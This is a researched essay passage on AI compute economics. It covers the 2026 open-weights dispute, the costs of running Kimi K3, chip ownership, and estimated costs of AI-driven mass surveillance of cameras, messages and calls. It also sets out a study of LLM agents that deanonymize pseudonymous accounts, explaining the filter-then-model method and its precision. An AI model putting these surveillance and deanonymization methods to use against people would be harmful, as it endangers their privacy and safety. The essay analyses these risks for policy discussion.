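Careful rewriting affects only what a person publishes from then on. It doesn't change a phone company's location records, a bank's purchase records, a friend's uploaded contact list or an old post that someone has archived. Much of what an organisation knows about a person comes from sources like these, which the person doesn't control.

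A model can help with some of this by asking data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, to delete a person's data. Brokers often each have their own form and proof-of-identity requirements. An agent can find the forms, fill them in, track replies and write again when a broker ignores the request. At 3,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per broker, contacting 500 of them would cost $32 with Fable 5.2 or 40 cents with Haiku 5.5, though following up would add to that.

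Whether the brokers comply depends mainly on the law. European Union law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions, but the United States has no general federal equivalent. California runs a website where a resident can send one request to every registered broker, which, without any AI, achieves much of what the agent would. A broker that deletes a record may later collect the same facts again, so the person may have to repeat the request.

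Finding trackers is a similar mixture. Software on a phone or home router can log which outside computers each app contacts, and a model can pick out the advertising and location-tracking companies and explain how to block them. A log of 5,000 lines at 40 tokens a line costs about $1.60 to read with Fable 5.2, or 2 cents with Haiku 5.5. But the model can examine only what the log contains. It can't detect a tracking tag hidden in a car unless a device picks up the tag's radio signal, and it can't determine what a company does with data after collecting it.

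### Harm that takes one person and one task

A stalker who wants to know who runs one anonymous account also needs only a few model runs. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports that an AI agent could identify people from pseudonymous material in minutes per person. Model access makes this kind of harm possible, and limits on chips would do little to prevent it because the attacker needs so few of them.

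The most serious version of this concern is about biological weapons. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei disputed that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development and delivery.

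Amodei was responding to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many other companies. It accepts that open weights carry risks, including modified versions that are hard to trace. But it argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to threats. It also argues that open models let many teams look for weaknesses at once, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see.

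Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signers sell chips, hosting or products that use open ones.

The letter makes its case about cybersecurity and doesn't mention biology, where the same reasoning is weaker. A defender who finds a software flaw with AI can often write a fix the same day, although getting everyone to install it takes longer. But a vaccine designed with AI still needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, and equal access to a model doesn't provide any of these.

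Amodei assumes that the materials are easy to obtain, but an attacker also needs the laboratory skill to grow and handle a dangerous virus. If most people would still fail at this lab work with a model's help, attackers have less of an advantage than he fears. He presents this advantage as a worry to investigate, and wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

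Wide access also increases the number of possible attackers. Suppose one person in 50 million wants to cause a pandemic and could do it with a given model's help. Five million users would probably include no such person, but a billion would include about 20, and the defence would have to work against every one of them. A company that runs its own model can try to refuse those 20 while still serving everyone else. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this, so it has to decide before release whether the model is safe to give to everyone.

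## Does publishing a model's weights spread power, or move it to those with the most chips?

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the model but not the chips to run it. In the summer of 2026, executives and investors publicly debated how much that matters. Supporters of open weights said publication would stop a few companies from controlling AI. Dario Amodei replied that publication helps somewhat but leaves power with whoever has the most chips.

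The costs of running a large open model support part of each argument. Anyone can buy a few runs for a few dollars from several competing sellers, but millions of runs take a great many chips, and a small group of companies owns most of them.

### The dispute of July and August 2026

Moonshot set off the dispute in mid-July when it unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights by the 27th. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3 came close to the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was meanwhile considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing US research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

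On 24 July, Microsoft, NVIDIA and many other companies published an open letter, hosted by Microsoft, urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by early August. The signers argued that when many organisations can adapt and run advanced models, competition grows among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, which would keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also asked policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, so they evidently didn't think that publishing weights was enough.

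Many of the signatories would profit from what they asked for. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips, CoreWeave and Microsoft rent them out, and free models give their customers a reason to buy or rent more. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that NVIDIA could also benefit because, if many companies each train and run models, none may be strong enough to develop its own chips. Google's and OpenAI's support is harder to explain this way because their best models are closed. Both stayed out at first and signed later, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

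Amodei responded on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and acknowledged that banning Chinese models would protect US developers from competition. He agreed with the letter that open weights expand access and give customers more control. He instead wanted measures including an end to sales of powerful chips to China. In his view, China can't build more powerful models than the United States without those chips.

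In August the argument turned to the concentration of power. Gavin Baker runs Atreides Management, an investment firm that had signed the letter. On the *All-In* podcast, he repeated a rumour that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called the rumour "complete and utter nonsense", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026).

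According to TechFeed's summary, Baker then described two choices for society if AI is dangerous. It can leave AI to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker preferred the second because history offers few examples of absolute power used well.

According to Shortform (2026), Baker also forecast that open models will process about 80% of all tokens, while the leading models will process 20% but account for 65% to 85% of the economic value. He expects this to prevent any one company from dominating. But by his numbers, a token from a leading model would be worth between 7 and 23 times as much as one from an open model. If only a few companies make the leading models, a good deal of concentration would remain.

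Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also supported open models. At a trade fair in Paris he compared restrictions on AI to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie. In August he added that societies need AI systems with different values for the same reason they need varied media. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, so he too has an interest in rules that don't favour the established developers.

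His argument is strongest for uses that need few chips. A university could adapt an open model to a language or point of view that large companies neglect, and serve a modest number of readers. The comparison with printing fails at larger scale because every answer from a model takes chip time, while a printed book can be reread for free.

Amodei replied to Baker on the social network X on 15 August. He called the choice between concentrating and distributing AI a false one. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers put more compute into them. He said open weights help but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", whom he identified as roughly the leading AI developers, "plus maybe hardware providers". He proposed regulation that constrains the largest developers and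 exempts smaller ones. He compared it to a court system, which can seem elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and co-host of the podcast, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to check what Amodei said about chips, but it doesn't make him wrong. If he is right, Anthropic is among the companies that hold too much power.

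### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and all of them have to fit in the chips' fast memory with room left over for the tasks in progress. The minimum number of chips therefore depends mostly on how much memory each one has. The H100 figures below come from Spheron, which rents out chips. The others come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models.

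| Chip | Minimum number for K3 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 32 |

Eight B200s have slightly too little memory to load the file. Almost no individual owns any of these systems, but a university department or medium-sized company could rent one.

They would also need someone who knows how to run it. A Hugging Face user tried an early version of vLLM on NVIDIA's H200 chips. Doubling the number of chips from 16 to 32 should have halved the memory each one needed, but the user found that it only fell from 130 gigabytes to 127. The user blamed a bug in the loading software, and a rival program loaded the same file without the problem. Problems like this usually get fixed within weeks, but a customer who buys access to K3 from a hosting company doesn't have to deal with them.

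The cost of running K3 alone is easy to estimate. On eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which are close relatives of the B300, vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for a single user. Suppose each chip rents for $5 an hour, which is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic:

- Rent: 8 × $5 = $40 per hour
- Output: 111 × 3,600 = about 400,000 tokens per hour
- Cost: $40 ÷ 0.4 million = about $100 per million tokens

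Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for the same model. Someone who downloads the free weights would therefore pay almost seven times as much to use the model as Moonshot's customers do.

More chips hardly help a lone user. Going from eight to 16 doubled the rent but raised the speed only to 118 tokens per second. Speculative decoding helps much more. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. This raised the speed on eight chips to 331 tokens per second and would cut the cost to about $34 per million tokens, still more than twice Moonshot's price.

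### Why serving many users makes each token cheaper

A hosting company can charge less because one set of chips serves many customers at once. To generate a token, the chips fetch the weights used for that token from memory and then do arithmetic with them. For a single user, fetching takes most of the time and the arithmetic units sit idle. If the chips process many users' tokens in the same step, they can fetch each weight once and use it for every token that requires it.

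K3 needs an especially large crowd for this to work well. Each of its layers, apart from the first, divides most of its weights into 896 groups, which engineers call experts, and uses only 16 of them for any one token. Two users will usually need different experts, so the chips can share little between them. If each token picked its experts at random, the amount of fetching would be:

| Tokens processed together | Experts fetched per layer | Experts fetched per token |
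|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 56 | about 570 | about 10 |
| 560 | 896 | 1.6 |
| 5,600 | 896 | 0.16 |

With 56 users the chips still fetch almost two thirds as much per token as for a lone user. With 560 they fetch a tenth as much, and with 5,600 a hundredth. Real tokens don't pick experts at random, but Moonshot designed the model to spread work evenly among them, so the pattern should be similar. (A few parts of each layer serve every token, and the chips can share those from the second user on.)

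The savings stop when the arithmetic units are fully busy or memory runs out, since each task in progress needs its own memory. Moonshot reduced that need by having 69 of K3's 93 layers store a fixed amount of data, however long the text becomes. Even so, Moonshot recommends in its launch post running the model on 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, which is at least eight times the minimum.

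For a busy system, vLLM reports more than 2,000 "TPGS". The post doesn't define the unit, but it presumably means tokens per second per GPU (one of these chips). At $5 an hour per GPU, that comes to about 70 cents per million tokens. If the 2,000 includes tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, the cost per million written tokens could be several dollars. Either way, the cost is far below $100, so scale makes each token cheaper as well as allowing more of them.

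Organisations smaller than the technology giants can benefit too. The eight-chip server would cost about $29,200 a month, which buys 1.95 billion output tokens from Moonshot. To match that, the server would have to average about 740 tokens per second all month. One person's use can't reach that rate even with speculative decoding, but a hospital or ministry with hundreds of regular users might. It would still have to pay staff to keep the server running.

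### What if each task needs a hundred times more compute?

The cost of a token matters more when each task needs more of them. Ord pointed out in his 2025 analysis of inference scaling that a model that needs 100 times as much compute per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. He concludes that this somewhat reduces both the benefits and harms of open weights, because many of the people who download them can't afford to use them at full strength. Wealthier users can also now get better answers from the same model, whereas in the first years of chatbots a rich person and a student got answers of about the same quality.

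Ord makes an exception for misuse that needs only a few runs. A hundredfold increase in the cost of each run makes mass fraud much more expensive, but it hardly deters someone who needs one dangerous answer, such as help with a biological weapon.

The table uses K3's prices to show where the increase starts to matter. It assumes 10,000 output tokens for an ordinary task and excludes the cost of input.

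| Compute per task | Cost per task | Tasks for $100 | Tasks for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0.15 | 666 | 6.7 billion |
| 100 times more | $15 | 6 | 67 million |
| 10,000 times more | $1,500 | 0 | 667,000 |

In both of the first two rows, the larger buyer can do about ten million times as many tasks as the person. A hundredfold increase therefore barely changes that ratio, and the person can still have six tasks done. In the last row the person can't afford even one task, so the published weights are of little direct use to them.

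### How much does extra compute improve the answers?

Early results showed large gains from using much more compute. In the 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once, beating the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. Tests that came with the bugs showed which attempts had worked. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a competition based on visual puzzles, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. It scored 75.7% with a modest budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

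By 2026, long reasoning had become the normal way to use a leading model. K3 always reasons before it answers, and its developers published its scores at the highest reasoning setting, so those scores don't show how much worse it does with less reasoning. One clue is that vLLM warns people testing the model that a low score more often means K3 ran out of tokens before finishing than that it got the answer wrong.

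K3's page on Hugging Face also lists scores with and without tools. In the first test below, the tools can include web search. In the others, the tool is the programming language Python, which K3 can use to enlarge part of an image or check a calculation.

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| ZeroBench (very hard image questions, five attempts each) | 23.0 | 41.0 |
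| CharXiv (questions about scientific charts) | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| MathVision (mathematics with diagrams) | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (university questions with images) | 81.6 | 83.4 |

Not all of the gain from tools comes from compute. Tools usually lead a model to take more steps and use more tokens, but they also supply things that tokens alone can't. The gains were largest on the two tests where K3 did worst without tools, while MathVision had little room left for improvement.

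The user of a weaker model can make up the difference with extra work only if the user of the stronger one doesn't do the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3 scored 56.0 with tools, while Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3 without tools and 63.0 with them.

For now, many individuals can afford to run even very long tasks. Moonshot says K3 spent 48 hours designing a small computer chip. If it wrote without a break at 111 tokens per second, it would have produced 19 million tokens, which cost about $290. K3 also took about two hours to reproduce an astrophysics result, which Moonshot says would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. By the same estimate, K3's run would cost $12. The true bills could be higher, because a model on a long task keeps rereading its earlier work, and Moonshot no doubt picked examples that went well. Still, a graduate student could pay for either run, whereas ten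 thousand chip designs would cost $2.9 million.

The need for extra compute may also be temporary. Ord points out that developers can use large amounts of inference during training and have the model learn from the results, so that it later reaches the same answers with less compute. Distillation can pass on an ability in a similar way. Once somebody publishes the improved model, everyone benefits from compute that only the developer could afford.

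Prices also vary widely between models. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5, $15 with K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and 87 cents with DeepSeek V4. One answer from Fable 5 therefore cost as much as 57 answers of the same length from DeepSeek V4. The 57 answers might well be the better purchase for a task with a reliable check, such as fixing a bug that comes with a test, but probably not for legal advice.

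### Who owns the chips?

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the large American cloud companies, including Google, together held more than 60%. Epoch bases these estimates on sales and company reports because the owners don't publish full inventories.

An earlier study by Pilz and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), looked at about 500 systems. Companies owned 80% of the computing power in the sample, up from 40% in 2019. Universities and governments owned most of the rest. About three quarters of the sample's computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

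The largest system in that study was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In March 2025 it had 200,000 chips, which cost about $7 billion. Most were H100s or closely related chips, and K3 needs 32 of those. Colossus could therefore hold about 6,250 copies of the model, each serving many users. A university with one 32-chip system has the same weights but could do only about 0.016% as much work with them.

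These figures support Amodei's claim for large jobs, but they suggest a different list of winners. He named the leading AI developers first and "maybe" the hardware providers. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Publishing weights hurts a developer that makes its money by selling access to its model, and it helps a company that owns chips and can now rent them out to run somebody else's model. This may be part of the reason Google and Microsoft signed the letter.

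David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West reached a similar conclusion in their 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that it doesn't by itself make the market competitive, because a few companies control the other things AI requires, including compute, data, the labour of preparing that data, and the software tools nearly everyone uses to build models. Releasing a model may even strengthen a company's position, since outsiders then improve technology that the company can use in its own products.

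Open models have improved a great deal since 2024. K3 matches or beats leading closed models on several tests, which makes its weights more valuable to anyone who needs only a few runs. But K3 also needs far more memory than the open models of 2024 did, so the argument about compute is no weaker.

Moonshot's experience fits both sides of the dispute. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Because Moonshot had published the weights, companies with more chips could serve the customers it had to turn away. Moonshot thus competed with much richer developers despite having few chips, but it relied on other companies' chips to do so.

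### What open weights still provide

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's control over who may use it, even if it doesn't change who has the chips. Anyone who wants to cut off a user of K3 has to persuade every company that could host the model to refuse that user, who can still run it on a private server.

Competition among hosts should also lower prices, but it has done so less than one might expect with K3. On the day the weights came out, the model marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers. Most charged the same as Moonshot, according to Willison (2026). The licence may explain this. It requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected notes that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold. Moonshot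 has asked for up to 30% of the revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by Exploring ChatGPT. "Open weights" can therefore mean that anyone may run the model, but large hosts must pay to sell access to it.

Competition between different models has lowered prices more. At K3's prices, reading the 200-page file from the earlier example costs $1.35, compared with the $3.60 that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Reading one such file for each of 300 million people would cost $405 million instead of $1.08 billion. One person saves $2.25 on something they could already afford. An organisation with $500 million could now afford the large job, though $1 million would still not be enough.

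Open weights also give some users privacy. A hospital that runs K3 on its own server doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone, which may be worth the $29,200 a month. Someone who uses K3 through a host still has to send the host their text, just as they would with Anthropic or OpenAI. Individuals mostly get privacy from much smaller models that fit on a laptop, and those can't do everything K3 can.

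Finally, nobody can withdraw a published model. The US government's order of June 2026 kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that the British government has since begun to assess how losing access to leading US models would harm the country. A ministry that has downloaded K3 and owns eight suitable chips doesn't face that risk. Its copy will gradually fall behind newer models, and Moonshot doesn't have to publish its own newer ones, though it released the larger K3.1 Pro in November.

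That security doesn't extend to very large jobs. A government can't recall the weights of K3, but it can restrict chip exports, as Amodei recommends for China, or order the cloud companies in its territory to stop hosting the model. Such an order would hardly affect the ministry with its own server, but a company that rents 50,000 chips to run K3 would have to stop.

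## Does watching a whole population need vast compute?

For decades, governments and companies have collected data on far more people than they could study. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) explains why. He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went, whom they contacted and what they bought, from spying, which means listening to what they said and making sense of it. Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everyone, but spying still needed a person to go through the recordings. Schneier expected AI to remove that limit, because a model can summarise a meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic, and can run in millions of copies.

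During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. If each file had 200 pages, Haiku 5.5 could read them all for about $4,500 and Fable 5.2 for $360,000. But the agents also had to infiltrate the groups to gather the information in the files, and a model that reads files can't do that.

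### What would it cost to watch every camera?

Cameras are an expensive case because they produce data all day, whether or not anything happens. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of having a model look at footage from every security camera in the United States. The calculation has four steps:

- One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year.
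- At 1,000 tokens per frame, one camera produces 3.15 billion tokens a year.
- At $0.10 per million tokens, processing them costs $315.
- For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

That is about 2,600 times as many tokens as reading a 200-page file on each of 300 million people. The cost is roughly a third of what the US spends on all its intelligence agencies. Human guards would cost far more, because covering every camera day and night would take about 21 million of them working full-time if each can watch 20 screens.

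The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change to the estimate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| One frame a minute | $5.3 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| 250 tokens per frame | $7.9 billion |
| $0.04 per million tokens | $12.6 billion |
| $0.30 per million tokens | $95 billion |
| 1 million cameras | $315 million |

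The lower price is for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, as listed by the price tracker LM Market Cap. The higher price is Google's for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At one frame a minute, 250 tokens per frame and the lower price, watching all 100 million cameras would cost about $530 million. At one frame a second, 1,000 tokens per frame and the higher price, it would cost $946 billion.

Processing fewer frames, or using fewer tokens per frame, reduces compute but loses information. One frame a minute is enough to record which cars are parked on a street, but two people can meet and exchange a bag between frames. With fewer tokens per frame, the model may also miss small details such as number plates.

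Of two other price estimates, one is higher than Patel's and one is lower. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that streaming video to Google's Gemini costs roughly 10 cents an hour, or $88 billion a year for 100 million cameras. He also cites Simon Willison's calculation that analysing 68,000 personal photos would cost $1.68. At that price per picture, Patel's 315 trillion frames would cost $7.8 billion.

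Patel's estimate covers only input. If the model also wrote a 50-token note about each frame, the notes would add about $7.9 billion at Haiku 5.5's price of $0.50 per million output tokens.

The camera count is harder to check than the price. Most cameras belong to shops, households and other private owners, and many store their footage on site. Someone would have to connect them to a network and get the owners' permission or a legal order before a model could analyze the footage. The row with 1 million cameras may be closer to what one agency could realistically connect.

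Having the money might not be enough to get this much inference, either. The job requires 10 billion tokens per second, which a model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second to process. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 10¹⁵ per second, and software might achieve 40% of that in practice. The job would therefore take around 200,000 H100s, as many chips as the whole Colossus system had in March 2025. A model with 31 billion weights, all used for every token, would need about 1.5 million. Only the largest technology companies and a few governments could get that many chips.

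### How much do cheap filters save?

Nobody has to send every frame to a capable model. Most frames show an empty corridor or a parked car, and simple software can discard them. Stanley writes that most commercial surveillance cameras already have some form of video analysis built in. With a filter, the cost becomes

cost = frames × (cost of the filter per frame + share passed on × cost of the model per frame)

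The next table applies two filters with assumed pass rates. The first keeps the 5% of frames that show movement, and the second, a small model, flags one in a thousand of those for a closer look.

| Stage | Frames a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's own motion detector | 315 trillion | Close to nothing |
| A small model at $0.10 per million tokens | 15.8 trillion | $1.58 billion |
| Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens | 15.8 billion | $126 million |

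The total is about $1.7 billion. Sending every frame to Fable 5.2 would cost $2.5 trillion, so the filters cut the bill by a factor of about 1,500. They also cut the number of chips needed for the small model from 200,000 to about 10,000.

However, the large model can't analyze anything the filters discard. If the motion detector passes on 95% of the events that matter and the small model flags 80% of those, only 76% reach the large model. Whoever builds the filters also has to decide in advance what counts as interesting.

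Storing the footage and searching it only when a question comes up avoids that second problem. Schneier points out that saved data lets an agency look back at people it had no reason to suspect at the time. Suppose the police want to know where a particular van went yesterday in a city with 10,000 connected cameras. Processing one frame every ten seconds from every camera for that day costs $8,640. Many city police forces could afford that for a murder case, but not for every bicycle theft.

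### Messages and calls cost much less

Text contains far fewer tokens than video. Suppose each of 330 million people sends and receives 5,000 tokens of messages a day, or about 3,750 words. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of them for about $60 million a year. Transcripts of an hour of conversation per person per day might add 12,000 tokens each. Reading them would cost another $145 million a year, plus the cost of transcription.

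| Job | Yearly cost | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cameras in one city, without filters | $3.2 million | A large city |
| Everyone's messages | $60 million | Most national governments and many companies |
| Transcripts of everyone's calls | $145 million | The same |
| 100 million cameras, with both filters | $1.7 billion | Large governments and the largest companies |
| 100 million cameras, without filters | $31.5 billion | A handful of governments and companies |

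So spying on what people say, the kind Schneier described, costs about as much as a few fighter jets, which is a small budget item for a national government. Reading one person's messages for a year costs 18 cents, but an individual could never pay to do the same for the whole country, so for individuals this kind of spying still depends on compute scale.

A cheap model that reads each day's messages separately might flag an open threat, but it would miss a lot, such as a joke that only makes sense to someone who knows the sender. Reading the messages with Fable 5.2 instead would cost $4.8 billion, so filters are useful here too.

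### Does the price really fall tenfold every year?

Patel assumed that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year. The cost of watching every camera would then fall to about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. The investment firm a16z described the same trend in 2024, reporting that the price of matching GPT-3's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens in three years.

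Later measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Other figures are much lower because they aren't for a fixed level of model ability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collected prices from 2020 to early 2026 and found that the cheapest class of models halved in price every 1.1 years, a factor of about 1.9 a year. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, expects the cost of running a trillion-parameter model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. A fall of exactly 90% would average a factor of about 1.6 a year.

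These rates lead to very different bills by 2030, starting from $31.5 billion in 2026:

| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Cost of watching every camera in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 10 times | $3 million |
| *The Price of Progress*, slower end | 5 times | $50 million |
| Du, cheapest class of models | 1.9 times | $2.5 billion |
| Gartner | 1.6 times | $5 billion |

Describing a camera frame is a fixed task, so the rates of price decline for a fixed level of ability seem the right ones. But the watcher gets those savings only if somebody sells an adequate model for less, and so far companies have mostly sold better models for the same money. In Du's data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash already cost $0.10 per million input tokens in February 2025. Haiku 5.5 costs the same in December 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists the model of that name at $0.20. Du also found that the quality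 available at a given price barely improved between late 2024 and late 2025.

If Patel's rate had held since March, the same ability would now cost about 2 cents per million tokens. Gemma 3 4B costs 4 cents, so a tenfold yearly fall is possible if a model that small is good enough. But the leading companies' price lists don't show a fall that steep.

Prices fell during 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI made Luna about 80% cheaper three weeks after launching it. Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens. Part of that drop came from customers switching to simpler models, and a watcher who already uses the cheapest model can't save money that way.

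Cheaper tokens may also lead agencies to do more analysis. If the price falls tenfold and an agency then checks each camera every second instead of every ten seconds, its bill stays at $31.5 billion. It could instead spend the savings on having the model compare each person with everyone seen nearby that week. When OpenAI cut prices, it similarly told business customers that large-scale document analysis could now "become economical to run broadly".

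As inference gets cheaper, costs that don't fall with it, such as storage, eventually make up most of the total. If a compressed frame takes up 100 kilobytes, keeping the last month of frames from 100 million cameras would require 2.6 billion gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $630 million a year.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Watching a population also means knowing who said what. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Simon Lermen and colleagues, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers chose 338 users who had linked their accounts to their real names, and removed the direct identifiers before the agent tried to identify them. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right.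 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

For 330 million people, that would come to between $330 million and $1.3 billion. This is only a rough bound on the cost of identifying everyone, and the success rate would almost certainly be lower. Lermen and colleagues say the profiles of people who publicly link an account to their real name were much easier to identify than most, since these people haven't tried to hide. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. Many people have no anonymous account or have written too little on it to be identified, while others have several.

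Matching also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In a separate experiment, the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, they found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Extending that trend to 100 million candidates gives about 27%, though nobody has tested it near that size.

This method used a filter like the ones for cameras. A search that needed little compute found the most similar profiles, and a language model then compared them closely. This greatly improved the results and took much less compute than comparing every pair. In a third experiment, on Reddit accounts, the filter had the drawback described earlier, because its shortlist of 15 left out the right person about a fifth of the time and no model could then find them.

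Mistakes also multiply with scale. If an agent named the wrong person as often as it did in the Hacker News test, a search covering 330 million accounts would produce about 24 million false identifications. Precision gets worse when many of the accounts have no match in the database at all:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, T is the share of those that the system matches correctly, and W is the share of those that it matches to the wrong person. F is how often it names somebody when there is no match. With T = 60%, W = 5% and F = 2%, 92% of the names are right if every account has a match, but this falls to 23% if only one account in a hundred has one. A system can compensate by naming people only when it is very confident. In the Reddit data, it could then identify, with 90% precision, about 9% of the people who had a match, even when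 only one account in 10,000 had one.

A government with legal power over a website may not need AI to identify an account's owner, because it can order the site to hand over the account's email address and connection records. AI identification matters most to those who can't give such an order, such as a foreign government or a private company. Their main constraint is access to posts and profiles, and Lermen calls restricting data access the most effective short-term defence. Websites can limit bulk downloads and block automated collection, which hinders someone who wants every account far more than someone who wants one.

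### Who can get the data?

Patel writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a third party, such as a bank, phone company or email provider. The Supreme Court has narrowed that traditional rule. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required the government to get a warrant before forcing phone companies to hand over seven days of a person's location history. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended that reasoning to shorter periods.

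Government agencies largely avoid this requirement by buying data. They argue that *Carpenter* applies when the government forces a company to hand over records, but not when a broker sells them. Just Security lists several military purchases that journalists and lawmakers have uncovered. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data that included people in the United States. Several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes browsing history and the contents of messages.

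At 50 tokens per record, a model could read everything added to that last database for about $180 million a year. Ordinary software can already search it by name or address for much less. A language model could also search for things that no field records. For example, an analyst could ask which people seem likely to attend a protest, and the model could infer this from what those people read and write.

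Few rules restrict such purchases. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up. Under a 2024 policy, intelligence agencies are expected to take extra care with sensitive commercial data, but each agency decides which data is sensitive.

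Data brokers sell what apps and websites collect, so an agency can buy location records for millions of people but usually can't buy the contents of encrypted messages or the footage from a shop's camera. The $60 million estimate for reading everyone's messages assumes access that no American agency is known to have.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

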